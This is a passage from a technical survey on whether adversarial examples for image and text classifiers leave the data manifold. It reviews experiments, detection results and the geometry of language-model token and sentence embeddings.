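Experimenters can most easily test whether attacks leave the data manifold when they have built the manifold themselves. Stutz and colleagues ran this test on FONTS, a synthetic dataset of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. A program shifts, shears, scales and rotates each letter at random and draws it at 28 by 28 pixels. The manifold is the set of all images the program can draw. They repeated the test on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, where they had to estimate the manifold from samples.

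### Distances from the manifold

To project an adversarial letter $\tilde{x}$ onto the FONTS manifold, Stutz and colleagues kept the letter and typeface fixed and searched for the transformation that came closest to reproducing the altered image:

$$\pi(\tilde{x}) = \mathrm{dec}(\tilde{z}), \qquad \tilde{z} = \arg\min_z \|\mathrm{dec}(z) - \tilde{x}\|_2$$

Here $\mathrm{dec}$ is the drawing program and $z$ holds the six numbers that set the shift, shear, scale and rotation. The program is differentiable, so the search followed a gradient for 100 steps. EMNIST has no such program, so for each adversarial character the researchers took its 50 nearest neighbours among real images, subtracted the original test image from each, and treated the flat space spanned by the 50 differences as the local piece of the manifold. They then used least squares to find the nearest point in that space.

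They projected 4,377 adversarial examples on FONTS and 3,837 on EMNIST. On FONTS, the projection was almost always the original test image, so the distance to the manifold was nearly the size of the perturbation:

$$\|\tilde{x} - \pi(\tilde{x})\|_2 \approx \|\tilde{x} - x\|_2 = \|\delta\|_2$$

If the manifold is roughly flat near $x$, the perturbation $\delta$ splits into a part along it and a part perpendicular to it, and only the perpendicular part adds to the distance from the manifold. When that distance is nearly as large as $\delta$, the part along the manifold must be small, by Pythagoras' theorem. The adversarial images therefore leave the manifold at almost a right angle. The EMNIST results agreed, although the estimate there was crude.

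Images with random noise added would also pass this test. A noisy image's distance from the manifold would be about 99.6% of the noise's size on FONTS and 97% with the 50-dimensional EMNIST estimate. The measurement shows that ordinary adversarial images lie off the manifold, but it doesn't distinguish them from noisy images.

Stutz and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect adversarial examples to leave the manifold perpendicularly. Suppose a classifier has learned its task so well that the expected loss $g$ is constant on the manifold near $x$. Then $g(x') - g(x) = 0$ for every nearby point $x'$ on the manifold, and as $x'$ approaches $x$ this difference approaches $\nabla g(x) \cdot (x' - x)$. The gradient is therefore perpendicular to the manifold, and so is the first step of an attack that follows it. But common attacks rescale the gradient pixel by pixel, which changes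 its direction, and the argument covers only the first step. Its premise also fails wherever the classifier makes mistakes on the manifold.

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, measured probability instead of distance. They trained a generative model called PixelCNN on clean CIFAR-10 photographs. It predicts each pixel from the ones before it, row by row, and the product of these predictions is the probability of the whole image:

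$$p(X) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

Attacks that changed each colour value by at most 8 out of 255 typically lowered this probability by several orders of magnitude. Song and colleagues gave each image a p-value of $(T+1)/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the number of training images and $T$ is how many of them were no more probable than the image. The p-values of clean test images were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as expected for images from the same distribution as the training images. The p-values of attacked images were clearly less even, though the difference was smaller for DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, two attacks designed to find the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

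A genuine but unusual photograph could also have a low probability, so a low probability doesn't prove that an image is off the manifold. Still, this method gave results consistent with those from projection, even though the two methods are very different. The descriptive reading is therefore well supported for standard attacks on images, although random noise also lowered the probability.

### Adversarial images on the manifold

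Stutz and colleagues also looked for adversarial examples that stay on the manifold. They changed an image's latent variables instead of its pixels. An encoder turns the image $x$ into a latent code $z$, and the attack searches for a small change $\zeta$ to that code:

$$\max_{\zeta} L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)), y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\zeta\|_\infty \le 0.3$$

On FONTS, the decoder is the drawing program, so every candidate is a properly drawn letter, perhaps a little larger or at a different angle. For handwriting, clothing and faces, the researchers trained VAE-GANs, generative networks with an encoder, a decoder and a critic that pushes the decoder towards realistic images. They trained one for each class so that altered images would keep their label. The decoder for 8s, for instance, was meant to draw only 8s.

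The attack worked, although on-manifold adversarial examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones. One was a handwritten 8 without its tail, and another was a pullover without its collar. These changes are meaningful to a person, whereas ordinary perturbations look like noise. Some outputs of the learned decoders were not strictly on the true manifold, and the faces in particular were often unrealistic. FONTS avoids this problem because its true decoder was available.

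Stutz and colleagues call on-manifold adversarial examples generalization errors, because such images could have appeared in an ordinary test set. If they are right, training on more data should make these examples rarer. As the researchers increased the training set from 250 to 40,000 images, the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell along with the test error. The link was close on FONTS and EMNIST and weaker on images of clothing, where the decoders were less accurate. Training with on-manifold adversarial examples also reduced the test error, especially when training images were scarce.

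A test set may be far too small to reveal such errors. Gilmer and colleagues studied two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, where each point's label is the sphere it lies on. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points, and it made no errors on 20 million more. They then ran PGD from random starting points, moving the point back to its own sphere after every step so that it stayed on the manifold and kept its true label. The search found errors at a mean distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

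A simpler network in the same study helps to explain how this can happen. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1,$$

where $z$ is a rotated version of the input. The network is right everywhere only if every $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1. After training on one million points, most of the 500 coefficients were outside this range, yet 20 million random test points again produced no errors. A random point's squared coordinates are spread over all 500 axes, so the sum depends on the average coefficient, which was fine. An attacker can instead concentrate the point on the axes with the worst coefficients. With unlimited training data, all the coefficients ended up in the correct range and the adversarial examples disappeared.

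Gilmer and colleagues then proved a limit that applies to any model on this dataset. Let $p$ be the model's accuracy on the inner sphere, $E$ the set of points there that it gets wrong, and $d(E)$ the average distance from a random point on the sphere to the nearest error. In $n$ dimensions,

$$d(E) \le O\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}\right).$$

A share $p$ of a normal distribution lies below the point $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ standard deviations above its mean. For 99% accuracy, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.33, and $\sqrt{500}$ is 22.4, so the leading term is about 0.10. A model that is wrong on 1% of the inner sphere therefore has an error roughly 0.10 away from a typical point, however its errors are distributed.

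Errors on a sphere are farthest from the other points when they form a cap around one pole. In 500 dimensions, a random point's coordinate along the axis through that pole has a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{500} \approx 0.045$. Nearly the whole sphere therefore lies close to the equator, and a cap that holds 1% of it must start at a height of 0.10, which is 2.33 standard deviations above the equator. Simulated caps closely matched the leading term, and 60 networks of three designs came close to the limit.

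Better accuracy increases the distance only slowly. At an error rate of one in ten million, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 5.2 and the leading term is 0.23. Errors are then 100,000 times rarer than at an error rate of 1%, but the distance is only a little more than twice as large.

One important difference between real images and the spheres dataset is codimension, the number of dimensions that lead off the data manifold. A sphere in 500 dimensions has 499 intrinsic dimensions, so only one direction leads off it. The midpoint between the two spheres is 0.15 away in that direction, and even a perfect classifier could have its boundary there. This leaves an attacker almost no room to move off the manifold, whereas character images offer hundreds of off-manifold dimensions.

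The other difference is variance. A sphere varies equally in all directions, but most of the variance of MNIST digits lies in about 100. Gilmer and colleagues showed that their limit doesn't carry over by constructing imaginary error sets for MNIST and comparing them with networks:

| Where the errors are | Share of digits misclassified | Average distance to an error |
|---|---|---|
| Far end of the highest-variance direction (constructed) | 1% | 6.59 |
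| Far end of a low-variance direction (constructed) | 0.01% | 0.084 |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 0.7% | 1.3 |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network | 1.4% | 5.0 (probably an overestimate) |

The ordinary network's errors were about five times closer to the digits than the geometry of the digits requires. The network trained on adversarial examples made twice as many mistakes on clean digits, but its errors were much farther away. So a small amount of test error does not by itself explain why digit classifiers are fragile. The constructed low-variance set resembles Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary because it contains hardly any digits but passes very close to nearly all of them.

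The experiments on FONTS and the spheres each refute the claim that adversarial examples lie only off the data manifold, but neither implies that on-manifold errors account for most of the tiny perturbations that fool image classifiers.

### Whether leaving the manifold causes the errors

Stutz and colleagues' training-set experiment is also relevant to the explanatory reading. More data reduced on-manifold errors, but ordinary attacks still succeeded about as often, unless the network had trained on adversarial examples. One would expect this if on-manifold errors and the failures under ordinary attacks have different causes.

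Song and colleagues proposed that adversarial images fool classifiers mainly because they lie in regions where the classifier had too few training examples. They tested this in part by moving images back towards regions with more examples. Their defence, PixelDefend, replaces each colour value, pixel by pixel, with the most probable value under PixelCNN within 16 levels of the original. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet classifier on CIFAR-10 when attacks can change each value by up to 8 levels. The last column is for feature squeezing, a defence that reduces the number of colour levels and smooths the image without using a model of natural images.

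| Change to the image | No defence | PixelDefend | Feature squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 85% | 84% |
| Random noise | 87% | 83% | 82% |
| One-step gradient attack | 15% | 46% | 20% |
| Repeated gradient attack | 0% | 46% | 0% |
| DeepFool | 6% | 80% | 75% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0% | 78% | 78% |

Noise cost the classifier only five points of accuracy, a tolerance that Song and colleagues attribute to a bias that many networks share.

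The recovery under PixelDefend may be weaker evidence for the conjecture than it looks, even though it comes from an intervention. Simple smoothing did almost as well against DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. Those attacks stop barely past the decision boundary, so almost any change to the adversarial pattern might undo them, whether or not it returns the image to the manifold. PixelDefend had a clear advantage over smoothing only against the two gradient attacks, and that advantage depended on the attacker ignoring the defence. An attack in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that took the defence into account cut accuracy with PixelDefend to 9%.

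Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, argued that attacks confined to the manifold are strong. Such attacks should be weak if leaving the manifold were the main cause of errors. One of their attacks runs PGD on the latent code of a generative model, much as Stutz and colleagues did. They compared it with ordinary PGD on standard and adversarially trained networks. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

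| Images | Training | Accuracy under ordinary PGD | Accuracy under latent PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 95.5% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| ImageNet | Standard | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 38.9% | 7.2% |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold attacks succeed more often on both standard and adversarially trained networks. For standard networks, this is true only on CIFAR-10, where the difference is two points. For adversarially trained networks the gap is large, but the comparison is uneven because ordinary PGD strictly limits the change to each pixel, while a small change to a latent code can change the image a great deal. These networks had also been trained against ordinary PGD but not against the latent attack.

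On MNIST, networks trained on latent attacks were 96.8% accurate against those attacks but only 2.1% accurate against ordinary PGD. Training on both kinds of example raised accuracy to about 96% against each. On CIFAR-10, the combined training also gave fair protection against both, with accuracies of 28.5% and 49.8%. These results fit Stutz and colleagues' evidence that a network can have two separate weaknesses.

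Xiao and colleagues' other attack allows a fairer comparison because it limits the straight-line size of the change. They computed the directions in which CIFAR-10 photographs of each class vary most and least. A standard network kept 12% accuracy when the attack could use only the 500 highest-variance directions, 22% when it could use only the 500 lowest, and 5% when it could use any direction. Both groups have the same number of dimensions, so the comparison avoids the problem that undermined the distance ratios for the dimpled manifold model. The attack did more damage in the high-variance directions, which is a serious problem for the claim that low-variance directions are especially dangerous.

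But many of the images that the attack produced in the top 500 directions were probably off the true manifold, because Salvatore and colleagues measured only roughly 10 to 20 dimensions for photographs of one class. The comparison also leaves out the 2,072 directions in the middle, which would count as off-manifold if the manifold really had 500 dimensions. An adversarially trained network's accuracy was also puzzling, at 59% and 66% under two restricted attacks but 73% under an unrestricted one. If both searches work well, an unrestricted attack lowers accuracy at least as much as a restricted attack of the same size, so the size limits presumably differed.

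Xiao and colleagues also offer a theory of why adversarial training neglects on-manifold examples. In their model, each class has a normal distribution, and the attacker raises the negative log-likelihood of the image. A step of length $s$ in a direction with variance $\lambda$ adds a term of order $s^2/\lambda$ to this loss, and the term becomes infinite when $\lambda$ is zero. The attack therefore moves images off the manifold, and training on them makes the network more robust only to off-manifold examples. The conclusion is plausible, but this loss measures how improbable an image is, so raising it moves the image off the manifold almost by definition. An ordinary classifier's loss measures errors in the predicted label and need not behave the same way.

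Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, study attacks that transfer from one network to another. They hypothesize that different networks have similar decision boundaries near the manifold, where the data constrain them, and dissimilar ones farther away. An ordinary attack on one network drifts off the manifold and exploits quirks that other networks lack. Their method passes the altered image through an "anchoring" operation before computing each gradient, which is meant to keep the perturbation close to the manifold. They attacked a ResNet-50 and tested the altered images on 12 other networks. Averaged over 16 combinations of existing attack methods, anchoring raised the success rate from 22.5% to 39.3%.

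Anchoring accounts for only part of the gain. The method also learns a starting point for the search that works well across slightly varied copies of the first network. When Liu and colleagues added the parts to plain PGD separately, the success rates were:

| Method | Average success on other networks |
|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 15.2% |
| With anchoring only | 20.2% |
| With the learned starting point only | 20.0% |
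| With both | 28.6% |

The default anchoring operation only resizes the image. This suppresses fine pixel patterns but doesn't project anything onto a manifold, and Liu and colleagues describe it as an approximation that takes little compute. Some diffusion models, which have learned what natural images look like, improved success by a further four or five points, which fits Liu and colleagues' hypothesis better. The rival account based on fragile features could also explain much of the result, if the patterns that networks share tend to be the coarser ones that survive resizing.

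Leaving the manifold is at best a partial explanation for adversarial examples in images, because a network can misclassify inputs that stay on the manifold, and noise moves inputs off it without causing many errors. A narrower claim remains plausible, that ordinary training leaves the labels just off the manifold poorly determined and that attacks limited to small pixel changes exploit this. The separate effects of natural data and adversarial training support this claim better than any of the measured distances do.

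### Detection from image embeddings

The distances that Stutz and colleagues measured cannot be used to detect adversarial examples. On EMNIST, they projected the perturbation $\delta$, which requires both the clean and altered images. A defender has only the altered image, and the perturbation is so small that the projections of the two images are very close together. On the concentric spheres, Gilmer and colleagues argue that detection is hopeless even in principle, because adversarial examples there have no property that distinguishes them from ordinary errors.

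A network's embeddings may separate adversarial images from clean ones better than pixels do. *GeoDetect* tests this on several vision-language models. CLIP embeds images and captions separately, while ALBEF and TCL also combine the two into one embedding. The detector compares an image's embedding with those of a batch of clean images, using scores such as the average distance to its nearest neighbours.

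Its theory assumes much of what one would want to prove. Clean and attacked embeddings both have normal distributions, and the attacker tries to make the embedding as improbable as possible under the clean distribution. No label or decision boundary enters into it. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the clean embeddings and $\lambda$ a positive constant, the best attack on an embedding $z$ is then

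$$z' = \lambda(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} z.$$

This formula multiplies the component of $z$ along a direction with variance $v$ by $\lambda/(v+\lambda)$. High-variance components shrink the most, so low-variance directions make up a larger share of what remains. But the factor is always less than one, so no component grows. If the manifold were a flat sheet through the origin, the attacked embedding would be no farther from it than the clean one. For the attacked embedding to be farther away, another condition must hold, for example that clean embeddings lie well away from the origin.

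The main theorem then assumes that clean embeddings lie within $\alpha$ of the manifold and attacked ones more than $3\alpha$ away. It concludes that an attacked embedding is, on average, farther from a random clean embedding than its clean original was. The assumed gap doesn't guarantee this. For example, if the clean points form a long line, an attack could move the point at one end to a position just above the middle. The point would then be off the line, but its average distance to the other points would be nearly halved. The case for the detector therefore depends on measurements.

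For CLIP, those measurements do suggest movement off the manifold. Attacked embeddings had more of their length in directions where clean embeddings have very little, and they were harder to reconstruct from the ten main directions of clean variation. But they also shifted strongly along the top 20 directions, so the attack moved them along the manifold too.

Detection was often close to perfect. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 50% is chance. The nearest-neighbour score had an AUC of 99.7% for one version of CLIP on ImageNet, and flagged 95% of the attacked images and 1.6% of the clean ones. If one image in a thousand were adversarial, about 94% of the images it flagged would still be clean. The attacks also targeted the embedding directly, so a large displacement is partly by design.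 An attack designed only to change a label might move the embedding less.

The next table gives AUCs on Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, for an ordinary attacker that ignores the detector and an adaptive attacker that tries to evade it. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates how many dimensions the data fill around a point, using the distances to its neighbours.

| Model and attacked embedding | Neighbour distance, ordinary | Neighbour distance, adaptive | LID, ordinary | LID, adaptive |
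|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (convolutional), image | 100.0% | 67.8% | 98.5% | 83.8% |
| CLIP (transformer), image | 100.0% | 61.2% | 99.4% | 31.6% |
| ALBEF, image | 99.8% | 51.4% | 95.0% | 71.8% |
| ALBEF, fused | 54.8% | 49.8% | 74.3% | 89.8% |
| TCL, image | 96.1% | 51.3% | 90.9% | 77.2% |
| TCL, fused | 32.9% | 50.6% | 84.7% | 91.8% |

Attacks on the fused embedding were hard to detect from neighbour distances even when the attacker did not try to evade detection. For TCL the AUC was well below 50%, meaning attacked images tended to lie closer to clean images than other clean images did. The neighbour score uses the image encoder's output, and an attack on the fused embedding may fool the model without moving that output away from clean data.

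*GeoDetect* describes its detector as robust to adaptive attacks, but the neighbour-distance results do not support this. They fell to between 50% and 68% on Flickr30k, and to between 68% and 74% on COCO, another set of captioned photographs. If those images still fooled the models, attackers can find adversarial images whose embeddings lie about as close to clean data as clean embeddings do. LID did better in most cases but clearly failed for one version of CLIP. Its higher scores against adaptive attacks on fused embeddings are odd, since knowing the detector should not make an attacker easier to catch. The search was probably not very good at evading LID, so a stronger one might lower those scores too.

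This evidence supports the practical reading for many attacks on image embeddings when the attacker doesn't know about the detector, but supports it much less when the attacker does.

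## Whether text embeddings lie on a manifold

The conjecture assumes that natural data lie on or near a manifold, and for text even this is uncertain. Texts are discrete, so an encoder such as BERT maps them to separate points. A smooth curve can pass through any finite number of points, so any finite set of embeddings trivially lies on a one-dimensional manifold. The assumption is meaningful only if it also requires that the manifold not bend too sharply and that the embeddings of new natural texts fall near it.

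Nguyen and Luu assume, without testing it, that the embeddings of natural texts lie along a low-dimensional manifold made of several disconnected pieces, and they train a generator with separate pieces to match. Their manifold is an idealization fitted to the embeddings, like a smooth curve fitted to the heights of a few hundred people.

### Three sets of vectors

Write $F(x)$ for the $n$-dimensional embedding of a text $x$. Three sets of vectors then sit one inside another:

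$$\{F(x) : x \text{ is a natural text}\} \subset \{F(x) : x \text{ is any token sequence}\} \subset \mathbb{R}^n$$

The natural set, the smallest of the three, contains the embeddings of texts that people might write. The reachable set adds the embeddings of all other strings of tokens, nearly all of which are gibberish. BERT's vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about $6 \times 10^{44}$ sequences of just ten tokens. The full space also contains vectors that no string of tokens produces.

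A word-substitution attack outputs a text, so its embedding is always in the reachable set, but it can fall outside the natural set if nobody would write the new wording. Adding a perturbation directly to an embedding can move it outside both sets. Some defences train models on such perturbations, so they may prepare a model for points that no altered text could produce.

Apart from rounding, every setting of the pixel values is a possible image, so an attacker can move in any direction. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's argument that high codimension is dangerous depends on this freedom. But someone who attacks a text classifier by swapping words can use an off-manifold direction only if some sequence of swaps moves the embedding along it. High codimension in the embedding space is therefore weaker evidence of vulnerability for text than for images.

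### Cones and clusters

Most of the early evidence about the shape of contextual embeddings concerns whether they are isotropic, meaning spread equally in all directions. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, start from the finding that the vectors of models such as BERT mostly fall within a narrow cone, so even unrelated words have a high cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between their vectors). They identify isolated clusters and low-dimensional manifolds within the cone.

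The cone by itself tells us little about a manifold. Suppose every embedding is the sum of one shared vector of length $\mu$ and a random vector of length $s$. In a high-dimensional space the random parts are almost perpendicular to each other and to the shared part, so the cosine similarity of two embeddings is about

$$\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2 + s^2}.$$

If $\mu$ is three times $s$, this is 0.9. The embeddings form a narrow cone but still vary in all 768 dimensions, and subtracting the shared vector would remove the cone.

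*A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy* (2021) reports a similar result within clusters. It sorted contextual word embeddings into clusters and subtracted each cluster's mean, which made the embeddings of BERT and RoBERTa almost isotropic but left those of GPT-2 far from it. The GPT-2 result contradicts Cai and colleagues, possibly because the two teams measured isotropy differently. The BERT result counts against the premise that text embeddings lie on a manifold, since a perfectly isotropic cluster would spread into every dimension and leave no direction off the manifold. But embeddings can be almost isotropic on one summary measure and still vary much more in some directions than in others.

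Not all models' embeddings form a cone. Machina and Mercer found in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* that the large Pythia models have isotropic embedding spaces. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that contrastive training, which typically pulls the vectors of related texts together and pushes others apart, makes embeddings of whole texts more isotropic. It also reports that the isotropy of recent models' embeddings varies with the task.

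A text classifier probably needs some clustering in its embeddings. *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (2024) argues that strict isotropy is incompatible with clusters and conflicts with the objective of a linear classifier. Fine-tuning BERT trains a linear classifier on the CLS vector, so it should bring the vectors of texts with the same label closer together. It is therefore plausible that the embeddings in Nguyen and Luu's models lie in separate pieces, though this doesn't imply that each piece is thin.

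Nguyen and Luu cite Cai and colleagues for the separate pieces, along with *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (Mamou and colleagues, 2020). *Emergence of Separable Manifolds* uses "manifold" differently, to mean the cloud of embeddings in one category, such as all occurrences of one word or all proper nouns. Mamou and colleagues sampled 50 occurrences per category and estimated how many categories a flat boundary could separate. The capacity is $P/N$, where $N$ is the number of dimensions and $P$ is the number of categories at which a flat boundary separates a random division of them into two groups about half the time.

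The categories became more separable from layer to layer when BERT was predicting a hidden word, but generally less separable when the word was visible, as in ordinary use. Fine-tuning BERT to label parts of speech reversed that decline for part-of-speech categories, so a fine-tuned classifier may differ from the original model in this respect.

These measurements can't show whether embeddings lie near a low-dimensional manifold. Fifty points span at most 49 dimensions, however they are distributed. Two categories can also be separable without any gap between them, just as a straight cut can divide a continuous sheet of paper into two halves.

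### Pieces of different dimension

A manifold in the usual sense has the same dimension throughout each connected piece. A stratified space instead joins pieces of different dimensions, called strata, like a sheet of paper with a wire attached. In *Unraveling the Localized Latents*, Li and Sarwate (2025) proposed that text embeddings form such a space.

The researchers took 500 texts from each of six datasets of reviews, tweets and news, and computed last-layer embeddings with several language models. They then trained a network to sort the embeddings into five strata and route them to seven simple models of differing complexity. For each stratum, they counted the principal directions needed to capture 75% of the variance. The counts ranged from 5 to 15 for RoBERTa, from 2 to 16 for Llama-3.2-1B and from 3 to 12 for a small DeepSeek model. Texts from similar datasets tended to share a stratum.

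The low counts give the premise some support, but the evidence for strata is weak. Li and Sarwate fixed the number of strata at five in advance, so their method would have divided even a single smooth cloud into five parts, probably with somewhat different counts. The 75% threshold is also lenient. If a flat approximation misses a quarter of the variance, a natural embedding's typical distance from that approximation is half its typical distance from the stratum's centre ($\sqrt{0.25} = 0.5$), so an adversarial embedding would have to move a long way to stand out.

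Other work also treats dimension as local. *Less is More* (2025) measures the local dimensions of contextual embeddings across datasets and stages of training, and uses them to track generalization and the effects of fine-tuning. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) assumes that contextual representations lie on a smooth manifold, but says this assumption could fail if the embeddings scatter widely around the supposed manifold and form a "thick" set instead. A sign of this is that the estimated dimension changes as the neighbourhood grows.

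### Counting neighbours

Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, turned a comparison of this kind into a statistical test. They applied it to token embeddings, not contextual ones. They treat a model's vocabulary as a random sample from an underlying space and examine that space around each token:

1. Compute the distance from the token's embedding $x$ to the embedding of every other token.
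2. Count the tokens within a radius $r$ of $x$, and repeat as $r$ grows. Call the count $N_x(r)$.
3. Plot $\log N_x(r)$ against $\log r$. On a manifold of dimension $d$, the count grows roughly as $r^d$, so the plot is a straight line with slope $d$. On a flat sheet, for example, doubling the radius quadruples the count, and the slope is $\log 4 / \log 2 = 2$.
4. Estimate the slope at each radius and look for abrupt changes. If the slope changes significantly, reject the hypothesis that the space is a manifold near this token.

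A thin ribbon would fail this test even though it is a simple object. A circle much smaller than the ribbon's width sees a two-dimensional surface, while a larger one sees something close to a line, so the slope falls from 2 to 1. Robinson and colleagues therefore also test a looser hypothesis, that the space is a fibre bundle. Roughly speaking, this allows one set of dimensions at small distances and fewer at larger ones:

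$$N_x(r) \sim r^{d_1} \ \text{ for } r \le \rho, \qquad N_x(r) \sim r^{d_2} \ \text{ for } \rho < r < \tau, \qquad d_2 \le d_1$$

Here $\rho$ is the radius at which the slope changes, and $\tau$ is the reach, the distance from the manifold within which every point has a unique nearest point on it. In a fibre bundle, the slope can fall but not rise as the radius grows. The slope would rise for a point on the wire attached to the sheet of paper, because a growing circle around that point contains only the wire at first and later includes part of the sheet.

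The reach also limits what the test can establish. If two smooth pieces lie close together, a growing circle around a point on one piece eventually includes part of the other, and the slope rises there too. Only slope changes at radii below the reach are evidence against a manifold, and Robinson and colleagues estimated the reach by inspecting the plots of a random sample of tokens. So a rejection means that the space is not a manifold with a large reach, but it could still be a manifold that curves sharply or has pieces close together.

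Robinson and colleagues tested four open language models at a significance level of 0.001:

| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejections | Fibre-bundle rejections | Median dimension, small radius | Median dimension, large radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 19 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 1 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 108 | 5 |

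A space is a manifold only if it meets the definition at every point, so a single correct rejection refutes the hypothesis. Only about one token in a thousand led to a rejection, but passing the test doesn't show that the space is smooth around the other tokens.

The number of rejections is suspiciously close to what chance would produce without a correction for multiple testing. At a significance level of 0.001, uncorrected tests would give about 50 false rejections each for GPT-2 and Pythia and 32 each for Llemma and Mistral. Robinson and colleagues report making the correction. If they did, chance should rarely produce even one rejection, and the resemblance is a coincidence. If the published p-values were uncorrected, most of the rejections could be noise, but the most extreme token in each model would still have less than a 1% chance of arising by accident. Running the same test on artificial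 data from a known manifold would show how often it rejects falsely.

Several of the tokens, such as "affect" and "monitor", have more than one meaning, and Robinson and colleagues suggest that multiple meanings may cause irregularities. But most common English words have several meanings, and the test rejected hardly any of them. GPT-2's list also includes "laughable", which Ren and colleagues swapped into a film review to fool a classifier. Their attack targeted a different model, so the match doesn't show much.

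### Short vectors and inflated dimensions

Robinson and colleagues also argue that token embedding spaces can't be manifolds overall, because the estimated dimension varies widely between tokens. At small radius, the estimates for the middle half of GPT-2's tokens range from 20 to 531. In *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, Quemy (2026) traced most of this variation to a group of unusually short vectors.

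In a high-dimensional space, two vectors of typical length $\ell$ that point in unrelated directions are about $1.41\,\ell$ apart. A vector three-quarters as long is about $1.25\,\ell$ from either of them. So the short vectors are the nearest neighbours of most other tokens, all at nearly the same distance. The count of neighbours within a given radius jumps as the radius passes that distance. If the count went from 10 to 1,000 while the radius grew by 1%, the slope of log count against log radius would be $\log 100 / \log 1.01$, or about 463, whatever the real dimension.

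Quemy ran Robinson and colleagues' released test on 4,000 GPT-2 tokens, then removed the tenth of the vocabulary with the shortest embedding vectors and ran it again. The median dimension at small radius fell from 507 to 41, and the share of tokens with a dimension above 300 fell from 82% to zero. At large radius, where the short vectors matter less, the median changed only from 46 to 57. The number of rejected tokens fell from three to two. Quemy doesn't explain those rejections, but an uncorrected test at the 0.001 level is expected to reject about four tokens by chance.

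The short vectors had a similar effect in other models. One standard estimate of the dimension of Pythia's token embeddings rose from 27 to 122 as the models grew from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Without the shortest tenth of the vectors, the estimate stayed between about 10 and 17 at every model size. Quemy also divided the vocabularies of eleven models into regions of at most 800 tokens. Without the short vectors, the typical region's estimated dimension was within about 10% of the whole vocabulary's.

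Estimates that pool hundreds of tokens suggest one space of roughly constant dimension more than a collection of very different strata. But *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee et al., 2025) reports that dimension varies across individual tokens and that low-dimensional tokens often form clusters of related meaning. Both findings could be right, because pooling can hide differences between tokens. Either way, very high dimension estimates at small radius are no longer good evidence against a manifold.

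### From tokens to whole texts

Showing that token embeddings don't lie on a manifold wouldn't settle whether the vectors that a text classifier uses do. A vocabulary's token embeddings are tens of thousands of fixed points, while the CLS vector depends on every token in a text and on all the layers that process them. Robinson and colleagues distinguish token embeddings from sequence embeddings, which the model computes later. They did not test any of the three models that Nguyen and Luu used.

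Computation between the two stages could remove an irregularity or create one. Two crossing lines do not form a manifold, because the crossing point looks different from its surroundings. Projecting the cross onto one of its lines leaves only that line, which is a manifold. Conversely, twisting a smooth loop into a figure eight creates a crossing.

Robinson and colleagues prove two results about what happens to irregularities after the lookup. One is that an irregularity in the token space carries over to the space of token sequences, which combines one copy of the token space for each position. In the example of the cross, adding a second position that varies along a line turns the two crossing lines into two crossing planes. Context therefore can't be relied on to remove the irregularity before the layers have processed the sequence.

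The other result concerns the output. Let $w$ be the number of tokens in the context, $\ell$ the number of coordinates in a token's vector, and $d$ the dimension of a manifold large enough to contain all the token embeddings. For a generic transformer (roughly, all but exceptional ones), irregularities persist into the model's response if one observes $m$ output tokens and

$$2wd < m\ell \le w\ell.$$

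The left-hand inequality ensures that the output has enough dimensions to avoid crossings. A loop of string pressed flat on a table may cross itself, but in three dimensions a slight nudge separates the strands. More generally, a typical smooth map merges no points of a space if the target has more than twice as many dimensions as the space. Here the input space has $wd$ dimensions and the observed output has $m\ell$. If the map merges no points, it can't flatten the cross onto a line.

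GPT-2 has $w = 1{,}024$ and $\ell = 768$. The theorem requires 38 output tokens for the large-radius dimension of 14, but 1,038, more than the context allows, for the small-radius dimension of 389. Mistral and Pythia meet the condition with either estimate. But these dimensions are medians, so half the tokens have higher estimates, and a manifold containing all the tokens might need more dimensions. Training could also produce one of the exceptional transformers that the theorem excludes.

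A classifier that uses only one CLS vector gets far less output. Setting $m = 1$ and $\ell = 768$ gives $wd < 384$, so with $d = 10$ the condition holds only for texts of up to 38 tokens. Most film reviews are longer, so the theorem does not apply to them, and irregularities among their tokens may or may not carry over to the CLS vector.

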